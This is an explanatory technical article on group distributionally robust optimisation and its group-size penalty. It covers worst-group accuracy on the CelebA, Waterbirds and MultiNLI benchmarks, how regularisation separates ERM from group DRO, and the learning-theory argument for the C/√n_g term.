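# Group distributionally robust optimisation with penalties that depend on group size

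## Groups, group sizes and the worst-group objective

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a machine-learning model on data that people have already divided into groups. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training examples, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is on one example. Group DRO instead minimises the loss on the model's worst group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) extended this method with a size penalty, an extra term that is larger for groups with fewer training examples.

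In one of their experiments, they trained a neural network to decide whether the person in a photograph has blond hair. It was right on 94.8% of new photographs, but on only 41.1% of those showing blond men, which is worse than tossing a coin. Overall accuracy was still high because blond men are rare in the data. Only 180 of the 19,962 test photographs show one, according to the counts in *ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding such groups automatically. At 41.1% accuracy, the network got 106 of those 180 wrong, and correcting all 106 would have raised its overall accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

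### Groups, averages and spurious correlations

A group is a subset of the data defined before training. In most work on group DRO, each example has a label, which the model must predict (blond or not), and an attribute, which it need not predict (man or woman). Each combination of label and attribute forms one group, so two labels and two attribute values give four groups. The group size, n_g, is the number of training examples in group g. A group can be very small even when neither its label nor its attribute is rare. In the hair-colour data, 42% of the training photographs show men and 15% show blond people, but less than 1% show blond men.

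The technical name for ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It chooses the model's parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts, so as to minimise the average loss over all n training examples. If L_g(θ) stands for the average training loss in group g, ERM minimises

Σ_g (n_g / n) · L_g(θ).

Each group's weight in the ERM objective is therefore proportional to its size. The 1,387 blond men among the 162,770 training photographs have a weight of 0.0085, and non-blond women have a weight of 0.44. Lowering the loss on non-blond women by 0.01 reduces the objective as much as lowering the loss on blond men by 0.52.

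A model usually does badly on a small group because of a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in most training data but fails in some groups. In the hair-colour data, about 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so a model that treats a male face as evidence against blond hair is right about most men but can misclassify the blond ones. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, point to cases outside the laboratory: chest X-ray classifiers that picked up the scanner's physical features and then failed at new hospitals, and hate-speech detectors that relied on dialect differences and so raised disproportionately many false alarms.

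As in the dialect case, the small group is often a demographic minority, and a model with high average accuracy can still fail most of that group's members. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) link the problem to fairness research for this reason in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Researchers have since tried group DRO on data about patients, speakers and survey respondents.

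Worst-group accuracy is the test accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate, which is 41.1% in the hair-colour example. This is often, but not always, the smallest group. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained overparameterised models, meaning models large enough to fit every training example. These models had the highest test error on the smallest groups, even though they made no mistakes on those groups' training examples.

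### The objective, and why the worst mixture is a single group

Suppose that nobody knows in what proportions the groups will turn up in future. New data is then some mixture of the groups, with group weights q_g that are non-negative and sum to one. Write R_g(θ) for the model's expected loss on new data from group g. Its expected loss on the mixture is

Σ_g q_g · R_g(θ).

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) means choosing the model that does best under the worst distribution in some set. In group DRO, as Sagawa and colleagues define it, the set contains every mixture of the groups.

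No mixture of groups has a higher loss than the worst single group. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when the worst group has all the weight. If two groups have error rates of 0.40 and 0.21, an equal mixture has an error rate of 0.305, a three-to-one mixture favouring the first has about 0.35, and the first group alone has 0.40. If two groups tie for worst, any mixture of the two has the same loss as either one. Because the loss is linear in q, maximising it over the permitted weights is a linear programme, and the maximum is reached at a corner of the permitted set, where one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

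The search over mixtures thus reduces to a search over groups. Since nobody can observe R_g directly, the training loss takes its place, and group DRO chooses θ to minimise

max_g L_g(θ).

If a model's expected loss is at most 0.3 on every group, it is also at most 0.3 on any mixture of the groups. This guarantee covers only changes in the groups' proportions, so it does not apply if the blond men in future photographs look different from those in the training data. It also applies to the expected loss R_g, while training acts on the training loss L_g. An overparameterised network can bring every L_g close to zero and still do badly on new examples from a small group.

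The group size n_g appears in the ERM objective but not in the worst-group objective, which gives an average loss over 56 examples the same weight as one over 3,498, although the former is a much less reliable estimate of the loss on new data. Adding the size penalty C/√n_g makes the objective depend on group size again.

### Where the idea came from

Earlier methods let the worst-case distribution put extra weight on any individual example, up to some limit on the total shift. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016, published at a conference in 2018), Hu, Niu and colleagues proved that when performance is measured by error rate, ranking classifiers by this worst case is essentially the same as ranking them by ordinary error on the training distribution, so the methods seek the same classifier as ERM. This result motivated their proposal to let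 only the proportions of user-defined groups vary, which removes most of the freedom that the worst-case distribution had in earlier methods.

Their version also limits how far the proportions may move. For one standard measure of distance, and a limit δ that is not too large, the worst-case loss works out as

R(θ) + √δ · √( Σ_g p_g · (R_g(θ) − R(θ))² ),

where R(θ) is the average loss and p_g is the share of group g. The second term is the spread of the loss across groups. Because p_g multiplies each group's contribution, a very small group adds little to the spread even when the model fails on it badly. Their experiments also showed a cost. On a small data set called "blood", with the two classes as the groups, the worst-case error fell from 62.3% under ERM to 36.7%, while the ordinary error rose from 22.4% to 33.4%.

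Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) applied the approach to language models in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*. They measured perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on reviews, and one trained on 10% reviews and 90% news had 43. They then sorted the sentences into topics automatically and trained on the worst mixture of topics in which no topic's weight exceeded a fixed multiple of its share of the training text. This lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training on the mixed text.

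Some groups are harder than others for every possible model, which can cause problems for any worst-group objective. Oren and colleagues found that, because news is less predictable than reviews, the raw loss pushed training almost entirely towards long news stories, including those on which the model could not improve further. They therefore subtracted from each topic's loss an estimate of how unpredictable the topic is. Sagawa and colleagues kept the raw loss. They also dropped the limits on the mixture, so the worst case is a single group, and applied the objective to overparameterised classifiers, whereas most earlier work had dealt with models that could not fit all their training data.

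### Who needs the group labels

Training with group DRO requires a group label for every training example, but the trained model receives only the photograph. Group labels cannot be used for prediction in this setting because each group is defined partly by the label that the model has to predict. For example, the group "blond men" already specifies the person's hair colour.

Labelling attributes by hand is expensive, and the labels are needed for model selection as well as training. Model selection means choosing among trained versions of a model by testing them on held-out data, called a validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models without attribute labels, the worst-group accuracy of group DRO, averaged over four benchmarks, dropped by 14.9 percentage points.

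The groups need not be exactly right. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the hair-colour experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender and added four largely unrelated attributes, such as eyeglasses and an oval face. Combined with the label, these five attributes made 64 groups. Group DRO, trained with strong regularisation (a measure that stops a model from fitting the training data perfectly), still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it used gender and 37.8% for ERM. Lipstick is a close stand-in for gender in photographs of celebrities, so the experiment provides little evidence about attributes that nobody recorded.

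### Three benchmarks

Most evidence on the size penalty and its alternatives comes from three data sets that are still in use. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) test on all three in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. The table gives the size of every group in the training data.

| Data set | Group | Training examples (n_g) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (4,795) | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
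| | Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| CelebA (162,770) | Women, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| | Men, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| | Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| | Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI (206,175) | Contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 27.9% |
| | Contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 5.4% |
| | Entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 32.7% |
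| | Entailment, negation | 1,521 | 0.7% |
| | Neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 32.3% |
| | Neutral, negation | 1,992 | 1.0% |

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of forest, ocean or lake. In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so the background matches the label in 95% of the images. (The count table in Idrissi and colleagues appears to have the labels reversed, since it lists 3,498 waterbirds on water and 56 landbirds on water.) In the test set they split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, which yields 642 waterbirds on land, enough to measure accuracy on that group with some precision.

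This construction affects what "average accuracy" means. Slides by Sagawa, Koh and colleagues for the 2019 paper give an ERM model's error in each group: 0.4% for landbirds on land, 5% for waterbirds on water, 21% for landbirds on water and 40% for waterbirds on land. They weight these errors by each group's share of the training data, which gives an average error of about 3%. An unweighted average over the test photographs would be about 13%. The errors rise as the groups get smaller, but the two smallest groups are also the two in which the background is misleading, so the effects of group size and the spurious correlation cannot be separated using these figures alone.

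Some of the bird labels are also wrong. The script that sorted the species searched for names as strings of letters, and *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that it found "Tern" inside "Western". As a result, Western Meadowlarks and Western Wood-Pewees, both landbirds, are labelled as waterbirds, and some of the 56 waterbirds on land may actually be landbirds. Group sizes also differ between versions of the data. Holstege and colleagues list 3,486 landbirds on land and 1,069 waterbirds on water, and their validation set has 13 waterbirds on land, while the usual one has 133.

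CelebA, the source of the hair-colour example, consists of real photographs of celebrities. Blond men are equally rare in the training, validation and test sets defined by its creators. The test set contains 180 photographs of blond men, so one more error lowers the accuracy on that group by more than half a percentage point.

MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to predict whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing"). Crowdworkers used these words in many of the contradictions they wrote, so 76% of the training pairs with a negation are contradictions, against 30% of the pairs without one. The smallest group is the 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence has a negation and follows from the first. Sagawa and colleagues measured an average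 accuracy of 82.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 65.7% under ERM, a narrower gap than on Waterbirds (97.3% and 60.0%) or CelebA.

Results on MultiNLI deserve less weight than results on Waterbirds and CelebA. Bell and colleagues argue that a sound benchmark should rank training methods much as other benchmarks do if their spurious correlations make them similarly difficult. On their measure of agreement, Waterbirds scored 0.41 and CelebA 0.34, while MultiNLI scored −0.04, which is essentially no agreement. Even Waterbirds and CelebA gave only mildly similar results across methods.

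The smallest group in each of the three data sets makes up close to 1% of the examples, but the sizes of these groups differ greatly. CelebA has about 25 times as many blond men as Waterbirds has waterbirds on land. ERM weights each group by its share of the data, while the size penalty depends on the number of examples in the group. With the same constant C, the penalty on waterbirds on land is therefore about five times the penalty on blond men.

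## Why low training loss on a small group does not carry over to new data

Group DRO chooses the model with the lowest worst-group loss on the training data, but users of the model care about its loss on new data. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap. For group g it is

δ_g(θ) = R_g(θ) − L_g(θ),

the group's expected loss on new data minus its loss on the training data. The gap is usually positive, because training picks parameters that suit the particular examples it uses, accidental features included. Experiments estimate the gap with held-out data and mostly report it in accuracy: a group's training accuracy minus its test accuracy, in percentage points.

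The gap between training and test accuracy can differ greatly between groups. The ERM network that recognised 41.1% of blond men in new photographs had a training accuracy of at least 99.9% on every group, so its gap for blond men was nearly 59 points. Over all photographs, its accuracy was 100.0% in training and 94.8% on new data, a gap of about 5 points.

Sagawa and colleagues describe the gap between training and test accuracy as small on average and large for the worst group. This description fits the two image data sets better than MultiNLI, where average accuracy was 17 points lower on test data than on training data, and worst-group accuracy was 34 points lower.

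### Why the two objectives agree at zero loss

A loss cannot be negative, so if the average training loss is zero, the loss on every example is zero, and so is every group's loss. A model with zero training loss therefore minimises both the ERM objective and the worst-group objective.

The usual classification loss approaches zero without ever reaching it, but nearly the same argument applies. Write L̄ for the average training loss and n_min for the size of the smallest group. Group g contributes (n_g / n) · L_g to the average, so L_g cannot exceed (n / n_g) · L̄, and

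L̄ ≤ max_g L_g ≤ (n / n_min) · L̄.

The Waterbirds training set has 4,795 examples, 56 of them in the smallest group, so no group's average training loss can be more than about 86 times the overall average (n / n_min). Once ERM has brought the overall average down to 0.0001, no group's training loss can be above 0.0086.

An overparameterised network can fit all its training examples in many ways, some of which work much better on new data than others. For instance, it can classify most birds by their background and memorise the exceptions. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows that once memorisation has removed the remaining loss, training no longer pushes the model towards the pattern that holds in every group. The worst-group objective does not help, since it is equally low for all these solutions. Sagawa and colleagues write on a conference slide that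 group DRO "only controls training error".

The training procedure determines which solution the network reaches. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, for some simple models, group DRO does not reach a better solution than ERM, even though it puts more weight on high-loss groups during training.

The easiest case to analyse is a linear model with more parameters than training examples and a squared loss. Each training step changes the parameters θ by a weighted sum of the training inputs. The group weights affect the coefficients in that sum, but θ always equals its starting value plus a linear combination of the inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such θ fits every example, so any weighting that drives the loss to zero leads to the same model. Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with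 six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

In classification, the parameters of a linear classifier grow without limit as the loss falls, but their direction still converges, under mild conditions on the weights, to that of the max-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training example as far as possible from the decision boundary. The group weights do not affect this classifier either. For neural networks with a squared loss, Zhai and colleagues proved that the predictions of ERM and group DRO become arbitrarily close as the width grows. *Contextures* (2025) adds that the results also hold for other common training algorithms, such as Adam, if the training loss converges to zero.

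These theorems apply to models much simpler than the networks in the experiments, trained indefinitely. They make it plausible that ERM and group DRO perform alike when both fit the training data, but they do not guarantee it for a real network trained for a limited number of steps.

### The 2019 experiments

Sagawa and colleagues used ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, for Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT for MultiNLI. Both networks had already been trained on large general datasets. The researchers fine-tuned them (continued training them on the benchmark data) with ERM and with group DRO under three regularisation regimes.

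The first regime used standard settings and long training, with 300 epochs (passes through the training data) on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. For ResNet50, the standard settings include a weak ℓ2 penalty, which discourages large parameters by adding λ‖θ‖², a constant λ times the sum of the squared parameters, to the objective. The second regime raised λ from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The third kept the standard penalty but used early stopping, with one epoch on the image data sets and three on MultiNLI.

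The table shows the percentage accuracy on the worst group. The worst group in the training data may not be the worst group in the test data.

| Regularisation | Data set | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
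| Strong ℓ2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

Under standard regularisation, both methods fitted nearly all the training data. On CelebA they also had the same worst-group test accuracy, 41.1%. The 0.7-point difference on MultiNLI is smaller than the sampling error.

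Waterbirds does not fit this pattern. Without extra regularisation, group DRO was 16.9 points better than ERM on the worst group, although Sagawa and colleagues write that the two kinds of model perform similarly. The gap is too large to be explained by the limited number of test photographs, which produces a standard deviation of only about 2 points in each figure. The timing of the measurement may have played a part. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022), group DRO's worst-group validation accuracy on Waterbirds became unstable after about 100 epochs, although its training accuracy stayed close to 100%. A figure taken after 300 epochs could therefore have come out higher or lower. The evidence that the two methods perform similarly comes from CelebA and MultiNLI.

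With stronger regularisation, group DRO's worst-group test accuracy rose on every data set, to between 77.7% and 88.3%. ERM's worst-group accuracy barely changed on MultiNLI and fell on both image data sets, to as low as 6.7% on Waterbirds with early stopping.

Sagawa and colleagues had to lower the learning rate to keep training stable when they strengthened the ℓ2 penalty, by a factor of 100 on Waterbirds and 10 on CelebA. ERM and group DRO shared these settings, so the comparison between them is fair, but differences between regimes may not be due to λ alone. Some early-stopping training accuracies in the table are also well below the test accuracies. For group DRO on Waterbirds, training accuracy is 74.2% and test accuracy is 86.0%, probably because the training figure covers the whole epoch, including the first steps, when the network had learned little. The difference between the two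 figures is therefore not a meaningful generalisation gap.

### Why regularisation separates ERM from group DRO

Suppose a network already classifies the common groups well, and correcting its errors on a small group, waterbirds on land, would require larger parameters. Suppose this change would lower the small group's average loss by 1 and raise the penalty λ‖θ‖² by 0.05, with no effect on the other groups. Waterbirds on land have a weight of 0.012 in the ERM objective, so the change would lower the average loss by only 0.012, less than the increase in the penalty, and the ERM solution leaves the errors in place. In group DRO, the same change would lower the loss term by up to 1 as long as waterbirds on land remain the worst group, which easily exceeds the increase in the penalty.

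With the standard λ, which is 10,000 times smaller on Waterbirds, the same increase in the parameters adds almost nothing to the penalty. Correcting errors on the small group then lowers both objectives, so both methods fit every training example. With a strong penalty, fitting every example would increase the penalty by more than it reduces the loss, so some errors remain, and the choice of objective determines which ones.

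The training accuracies are consistent with this account. Under the strong penalty, ERM's worst-group training accuracy on Waterbirds was 35.7%, which matches 20 correct answers out of 56. The other 36 errors lower average training accuracy by only about 0.75 points. On CelebA, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 40.4% in training and 37.8% on test data. The generalisation gap had almost closed, but the network now misclassified most blond men in the training data as well. Regularisation thus replaced poor generalisation with high worst-group training loss, which group DRO can reduce.

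Early stopping has a similar effect, but it limits the number of training steps instead of the size of the parameters. One epoch on Waterbirds takes 38 steps in batches of 128 photographs. Under ERM, an average batch contains one or two waterbirds on land, so the network learns mostly from the common groups in that time. With early stopping, ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 7.1% in training and 6.7% on test data.

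Zhai and colleagues studied very wide networks trained with a squared loss. They showed that if a regularised model still reaches a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most an amount proportional to √ε. An ℓ2 penalty can therefore change the predictions substantially only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

Group DRO's lead over ERM in the table is partly due to ERM getting worse. With early stopping on Waterbirds, group DRO was 79 points ahead of ERM but only 9 points ahead of group DRO with standard regularisation. Early stopping improved group DRO over standard regularisation by 47 points on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI. To give ERM a better chance, Sagawa and colleagues also chose its ℓ2 penalty and stopping time by worst-group validation accuracy. ERM then reached 63.7% on Waterbirds, 47.8% on CelebA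 and 66.4% on MultiNLI, still far below group DRO with early stopping.

Group DRO's average test accuracy was close to ERM's. With early stopping, it was between 0.6 and 2.8 points lower. Under the strong penalty, it was 2.3 points lower on CelebA but 0.9 points higher on Waterbirds (96.6% against 95.7%). The gain on Waterbirds may occur because the same λ constrains ERM more, since the small groups' losses have so little weight relative to the penalty in ERM's objective. A trade-off between groups cannot explain this gain.

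The right amount of regularisation can be hard to find. On CelebA, a λ of 0.0001 was too weak and 0.1 worked well, but group DRO failed altogether when Nguyen and colleagues set λ to 1. For BERT on MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues tried seven values between 0.01 and 10, and all gave worst-group accuracies similar to or lower than those without a penalty. The case for regularisation on MultiNLI therefore depends on early stopping, which does not always help either. Zhai and colleagues cite broader benchmarks of real applications on which group DRO and related methods did not improve significantly on ERM, even with early stopping.

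### Newer and larger models

Later measurements, though often on the same network, confirm the uneven gaps. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports training and test accuracy for each Waterbirds group with a ResNet50 trained by ERM. The gap between the two was 0.4 points for landbirds on land and 1.4 for waterbirds on water, but 12.2 for landbirds on water and 12.7 for waterbirds on land. The two larger gaps are almost equal even though one group has more than three times as many training examples as the other, so group size alone does not determine the gap. This network had also not fitted its training data. It classified only 47.8% of the landbirds on water correctly in training and 35.7% in testing, so most of its errors on that group were already present in training.

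In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) again found a large gap for blond men on CelebA, with test accuracy levelling off at around 45%. Much recent work on new training methods still uses these older networks. For example, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tests on ResNet50 and BERT.

Better pretraining can reduce this weakness but does not remove it. Holstege and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal features of language models and found much higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI with DeBERTa-v3, a successor to BERT, than with BERT itself. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) kept four pretrained image networks fixed, including the more recent CLIP and DINOv2, and trained only a new final layer on Waterbirds or CelebA. Worst-group accuracy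 under ERM ranged from 20% to 84%, depending on the network and data set. Training ResNet50's final layer with group DRO instead of ERM raised worst-group accuracy from 51.0% to 65.4% on Waterbirds and from 41.6% to 75.7% on CelebA.

Using a larger model does not reliably solve this problem either. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned image networks with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters, and several sizes of BERT, without early stopping. Larger models did better on the worst group when the training data were suitably balanced between the labels. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable form of it, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as the models grew.

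Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that match images to text descriptions. In comparisons where only model size varied, the worst-group accuracy of larger models was on average 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars, a data set of cars with misleading backgrounds and objects. The quality of the pretraining data mattered more. On UrbanCars, models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. The models were not trained on either benchmark, so these results concern errors on rare groups in general, not the gap between training and test data. There is still little direct evidence about that gap for large models fine-tuned in full.

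### The gap that remains under strong regularisation

Strong regularisation narrows the generalisation gap, but the gap still differs between groups. On CelebA, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell by 6.7 points from training to test data under the strong ℓ2 penalty, compared with 59 points under the standard one. Waterbirds, whose smallest group is 25 times smaller than CelebA's, improved less. Even with λ at 1.0, Sagawa and colleagues measured a gap of 15.4 points for the smallest group (56 waterbirds on land) and 1.0 point for the largest (3,498 landbirds on land).

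The waterbirds on land also appear to have been the worst group in the test data, where worst-group accuracy was 84.6%. If so, their 15.4-point gap between training and test accuracy means that the network classified all 56 of them correctly in training, and that the lowest training accuracy, 97.5%, belonged to another group. Group DRO can therefore even out the groups' training losses and still leave the smallest group with the highest error rate on new photographs, because its objective has no term for the gap.

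## The size penalty and the argument for it

Ideally, group DRO would minimise the largest expected loss of any group, which includes the generalisation gap:

max_g { L_g(θ) + δ_g(θ) }.

Nobody can compute the gap from the training data alone, so Sagawa and colleagues put a simple estimate in its place. Their adjusted objective chooses θ to minimise

max_g { L_g(θ) + C/√n_g }.

The second term, C/√n_g, is the size penalty. The constant C is the same for all groups, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues call C a "model capacity constant", but they chose it by testing the whole numbers from 0 to 5 and keeping the one that did best on validation data. They present the penalty as a heuristic, with its form taken from theoretical bounds on the generalisation gap, which typically shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

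### Where the square root comes from

Consider a single model that somebody has chosen before looking at the data, and a loss that always lies between 0 and 1. The model's average loss L on n random examples from a group will differ by chance from its expected loss R. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the difference: the probability that R exceeds L by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this limit equal to a small number α and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − α,

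R ≤ L + √( ln(1/α) / (2n) ).

For α = 0.05, the last term is about 0.16 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.02 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The term is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

Training does look at the data, and it favours models that happen to suit these particular examples. The bound must therefore hold for every model that training could return. Suppose there are M such models and m groups. If the bound fails with probability at most α/(Mm) for each pair of a model and a group, then the probability that it fails for any pair is at most α. Putting this smaller probability into the formula gives, for all models and all groups at once,

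R_g(θ) ≤ L_g(θ) + √( (ln M + ln m + ln(1/α)) / (2n_g) ).

With a million models, four groups and α = 0.05, the last term is 0.40 for waterbirds on land and 0.05 for landbirds on land. Only n_g differs between the groups, so the term can be written as C/√n_g, where C is about 3.0 here. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) and *BARACK* (2022), two papers on training with missing or incomplete group labels, bound the error of group DRO in the same way, first across models within each group and then across groups.

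A neural network has infinitely many possible parameter settings, so theorists replace ln M with other measures of complexity. The resulting bounds are far too loose to set C. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, proved that the gap is at most 9√(D/n_g) for all models and groups at once, where D grows with the complexity of both. At α = 0.05, D is at least 5.1. Even with this minimum, the bound for a group of 56 examples is 2.7, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. The theory therefore motivates the √n_g, but C has to be tuned.

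If C is large enough for the bound to hold, the penalty also improves the theoretical guarantee. Under ordinary group DRO, the worst expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most 2c_g, where c_g = C/√n_g and g is the smallest group. *BARACK* contains a bound of this kind. Under the adjusted objective, the worst expected loss is at most max_g { R_g(θ) + 2c_g } for every θ. This guarantee is never weaker than the one for ordinary group DRO, and it is stronger when some model does well on every group and especially well on the smallest ones. It does not extend to a value of C between 0 and 5 chosen on validation data.

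### The link to structural risk minimisation

Sagawa and colleagues trace the idea of minimising an estimated upper bound to structural risk minimisation, a principle that Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, proposed for cases where the data are few relative to the capacity of the model. In such cases, even a training error of zero does not ensure a low error on new data. Vapnik therefore minimises a "guaranteed risk", the training error plus a confidence interval of

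√( (h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln α) / n ).

Here h is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the models can label in every possible way. The procedure arranges the models in nested classes of growing h, finds the lowest training error within each class, and picks the class with the smallest sum of training error and interval width. Larger classes fit the data better but have wider intervals. Limiting the size of the parameters is one way to form the classes, and it leads to the ℓ2 penalty.

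Vapnik's sum compares classes of models on the same data, so h varies while n is fixed, whereas the size penalty compares groups of different sizes n_g under the same class of models. The size penalty takes its form from the guaranteed risk but not its purpose, which was to control capacity. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, the strong ℓ2 penalty controls capacity instead.

### How large the penalties are

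The table shows the penalties at C = 2, the value that gave the best worst-group validation accuracy on Waterbirds. The CelebA rows use the same value for comparison. The group sizes match those in *Mind the GAP* (2024), a paper on another method for improving worst-group accuracy.

| Data set | Group | n_g | Penalty at C = 2 | Excess over the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.034 | 0 |
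| | Landbirds on water | 184 | 0.147 | 0.114 |
| | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.062 | 0.028 |
| | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0.267 | 0.233 |
| CelebA | Women, not blond | 71,629 | 0.007 | 0 |
| | Men, not blond | 66,874 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| | Blond women | 22,880 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| | Blond men | 1,387 | 0.054 | 0.046 |

Only the differences between the penalties matter, because adding the same number to every group's loss does not change which model has the lowest maximum loss. On CelebA the largest difference is 0.046, a fifth of that on Waterbirds. C would have to be about 10 on CelebA to match the Waterbirds difference, twice the largest value Sagawa and colleagues tried. A weaker effect on CelebA may be appropriate, since they found that the groups' gaps varied less there once the ℓ2 penalty was strong.

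### A penalty that does not restrain the model

Unlike an ℓ2 penalty, which restricts the model, the size penalty is the same for every θ, so training cannot reduce it. A large penalty on a small group makes the model fit that group more closely, because the group's training loss must be lower for its total of loss and penalty to match the other groups' totals.

Suppose that training on Waterbirds with C = 2 brings all four groups to a total of 0.30. The training loss is then 0.27 on landbirds on land and 0.03 on waterbirds on land. The usual classification loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 77% in the large group and 97% in the small one. The small group's lower training loss leaves room for its loss to rise more on new photographs.

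Each group's penalty is a constant, but it can change which model is selected because the objective takes the maximum over groups. Suppose model A has a training loss of 0.20 on both of these groups, while model B has 0.05 on waterbirds on land and 0.25 on landbirds on land. Ordinary group DRO selects A, whose worst loss is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for B. With the penalties, the worst total is 0.467 for A and 0.317 for B, both on waterbirds on land, so the adjusted objective selects B.

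In ERM, the same term does nothing. Averaging the adjusted losses with the groups' shares as weights gives

Σ_g (n_g / n) · (L_g(θ) + C/√n_g) = L̄(θ) + (C / n) · Σ_g √n_g,

and the last part is about 0.047 on Waterbirds for every model. Any other fixed weights would also turn the penalties into a constant.

The size penalty also cannot replace regularisation. On Waterbirds with C = 2, the adjusted objective cannot fall below 0.267, because that is the penalty for waterbirds on land, whose loss cannot be negative. A network that has memorised every training example reaches this minimum or comes arbitrarily close to it, as it does with the minimum of ordinary group DRO. The penalty only adds other solutions with the same objective value, such as a network with no loss on waterbirds on land and a loss of up to 0.233 on landbirds on land.

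### Whether size determines the gap

For two groups of equal size, the penalty is always the same. The theory that inspired it does not support this. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, the paper that Sagawa and colleagues cite for the 1/√n_g scaling, treat each label as a group and bound its error on new data by roughly

(1/γ_g) · √(complexity / n_g) + (ln n) / √n_g.

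The margin γ_g is the smallest amount by which the correct label's score exceeds the highest wrong label's score on any of the group's training examples. Halving the margin doubles the first term, as does removing three quarters of the group's examples. Groups of equal size can therefore have quite different bounds. The margin also depends on the model, which the size penalty doesn't account for.

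Examples from other groups also affect a group's gap. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) analyse a linear model in which two groups share all their coefficients except the intercept, a constant added to each prediction. A group's own examples are needed only to estimate its intercept, whose contribution to the expected loss falls as 1/n_g. Data from both groups help to estimate the other coefficients. A small group that resembles a large one can therefore have a small gap. The penalty on waterbirds on land is 1.8 times the penalty on landbirds on water, although You and colleagues found almost equal gaps for the two groups.

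*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) shows how much groups can differ in their need for data. The researchers fine-tuned classifiers on data sets of constant size while raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A chest X-ray classifier was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data contained any, but a skin-lesion classifier was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it was fine-tuned without any from that source. Neither a group's share of the earlier training data nor the initial model's performance on that group consistently predicted how much the group benefited from a larger share of the fine-tuning data.

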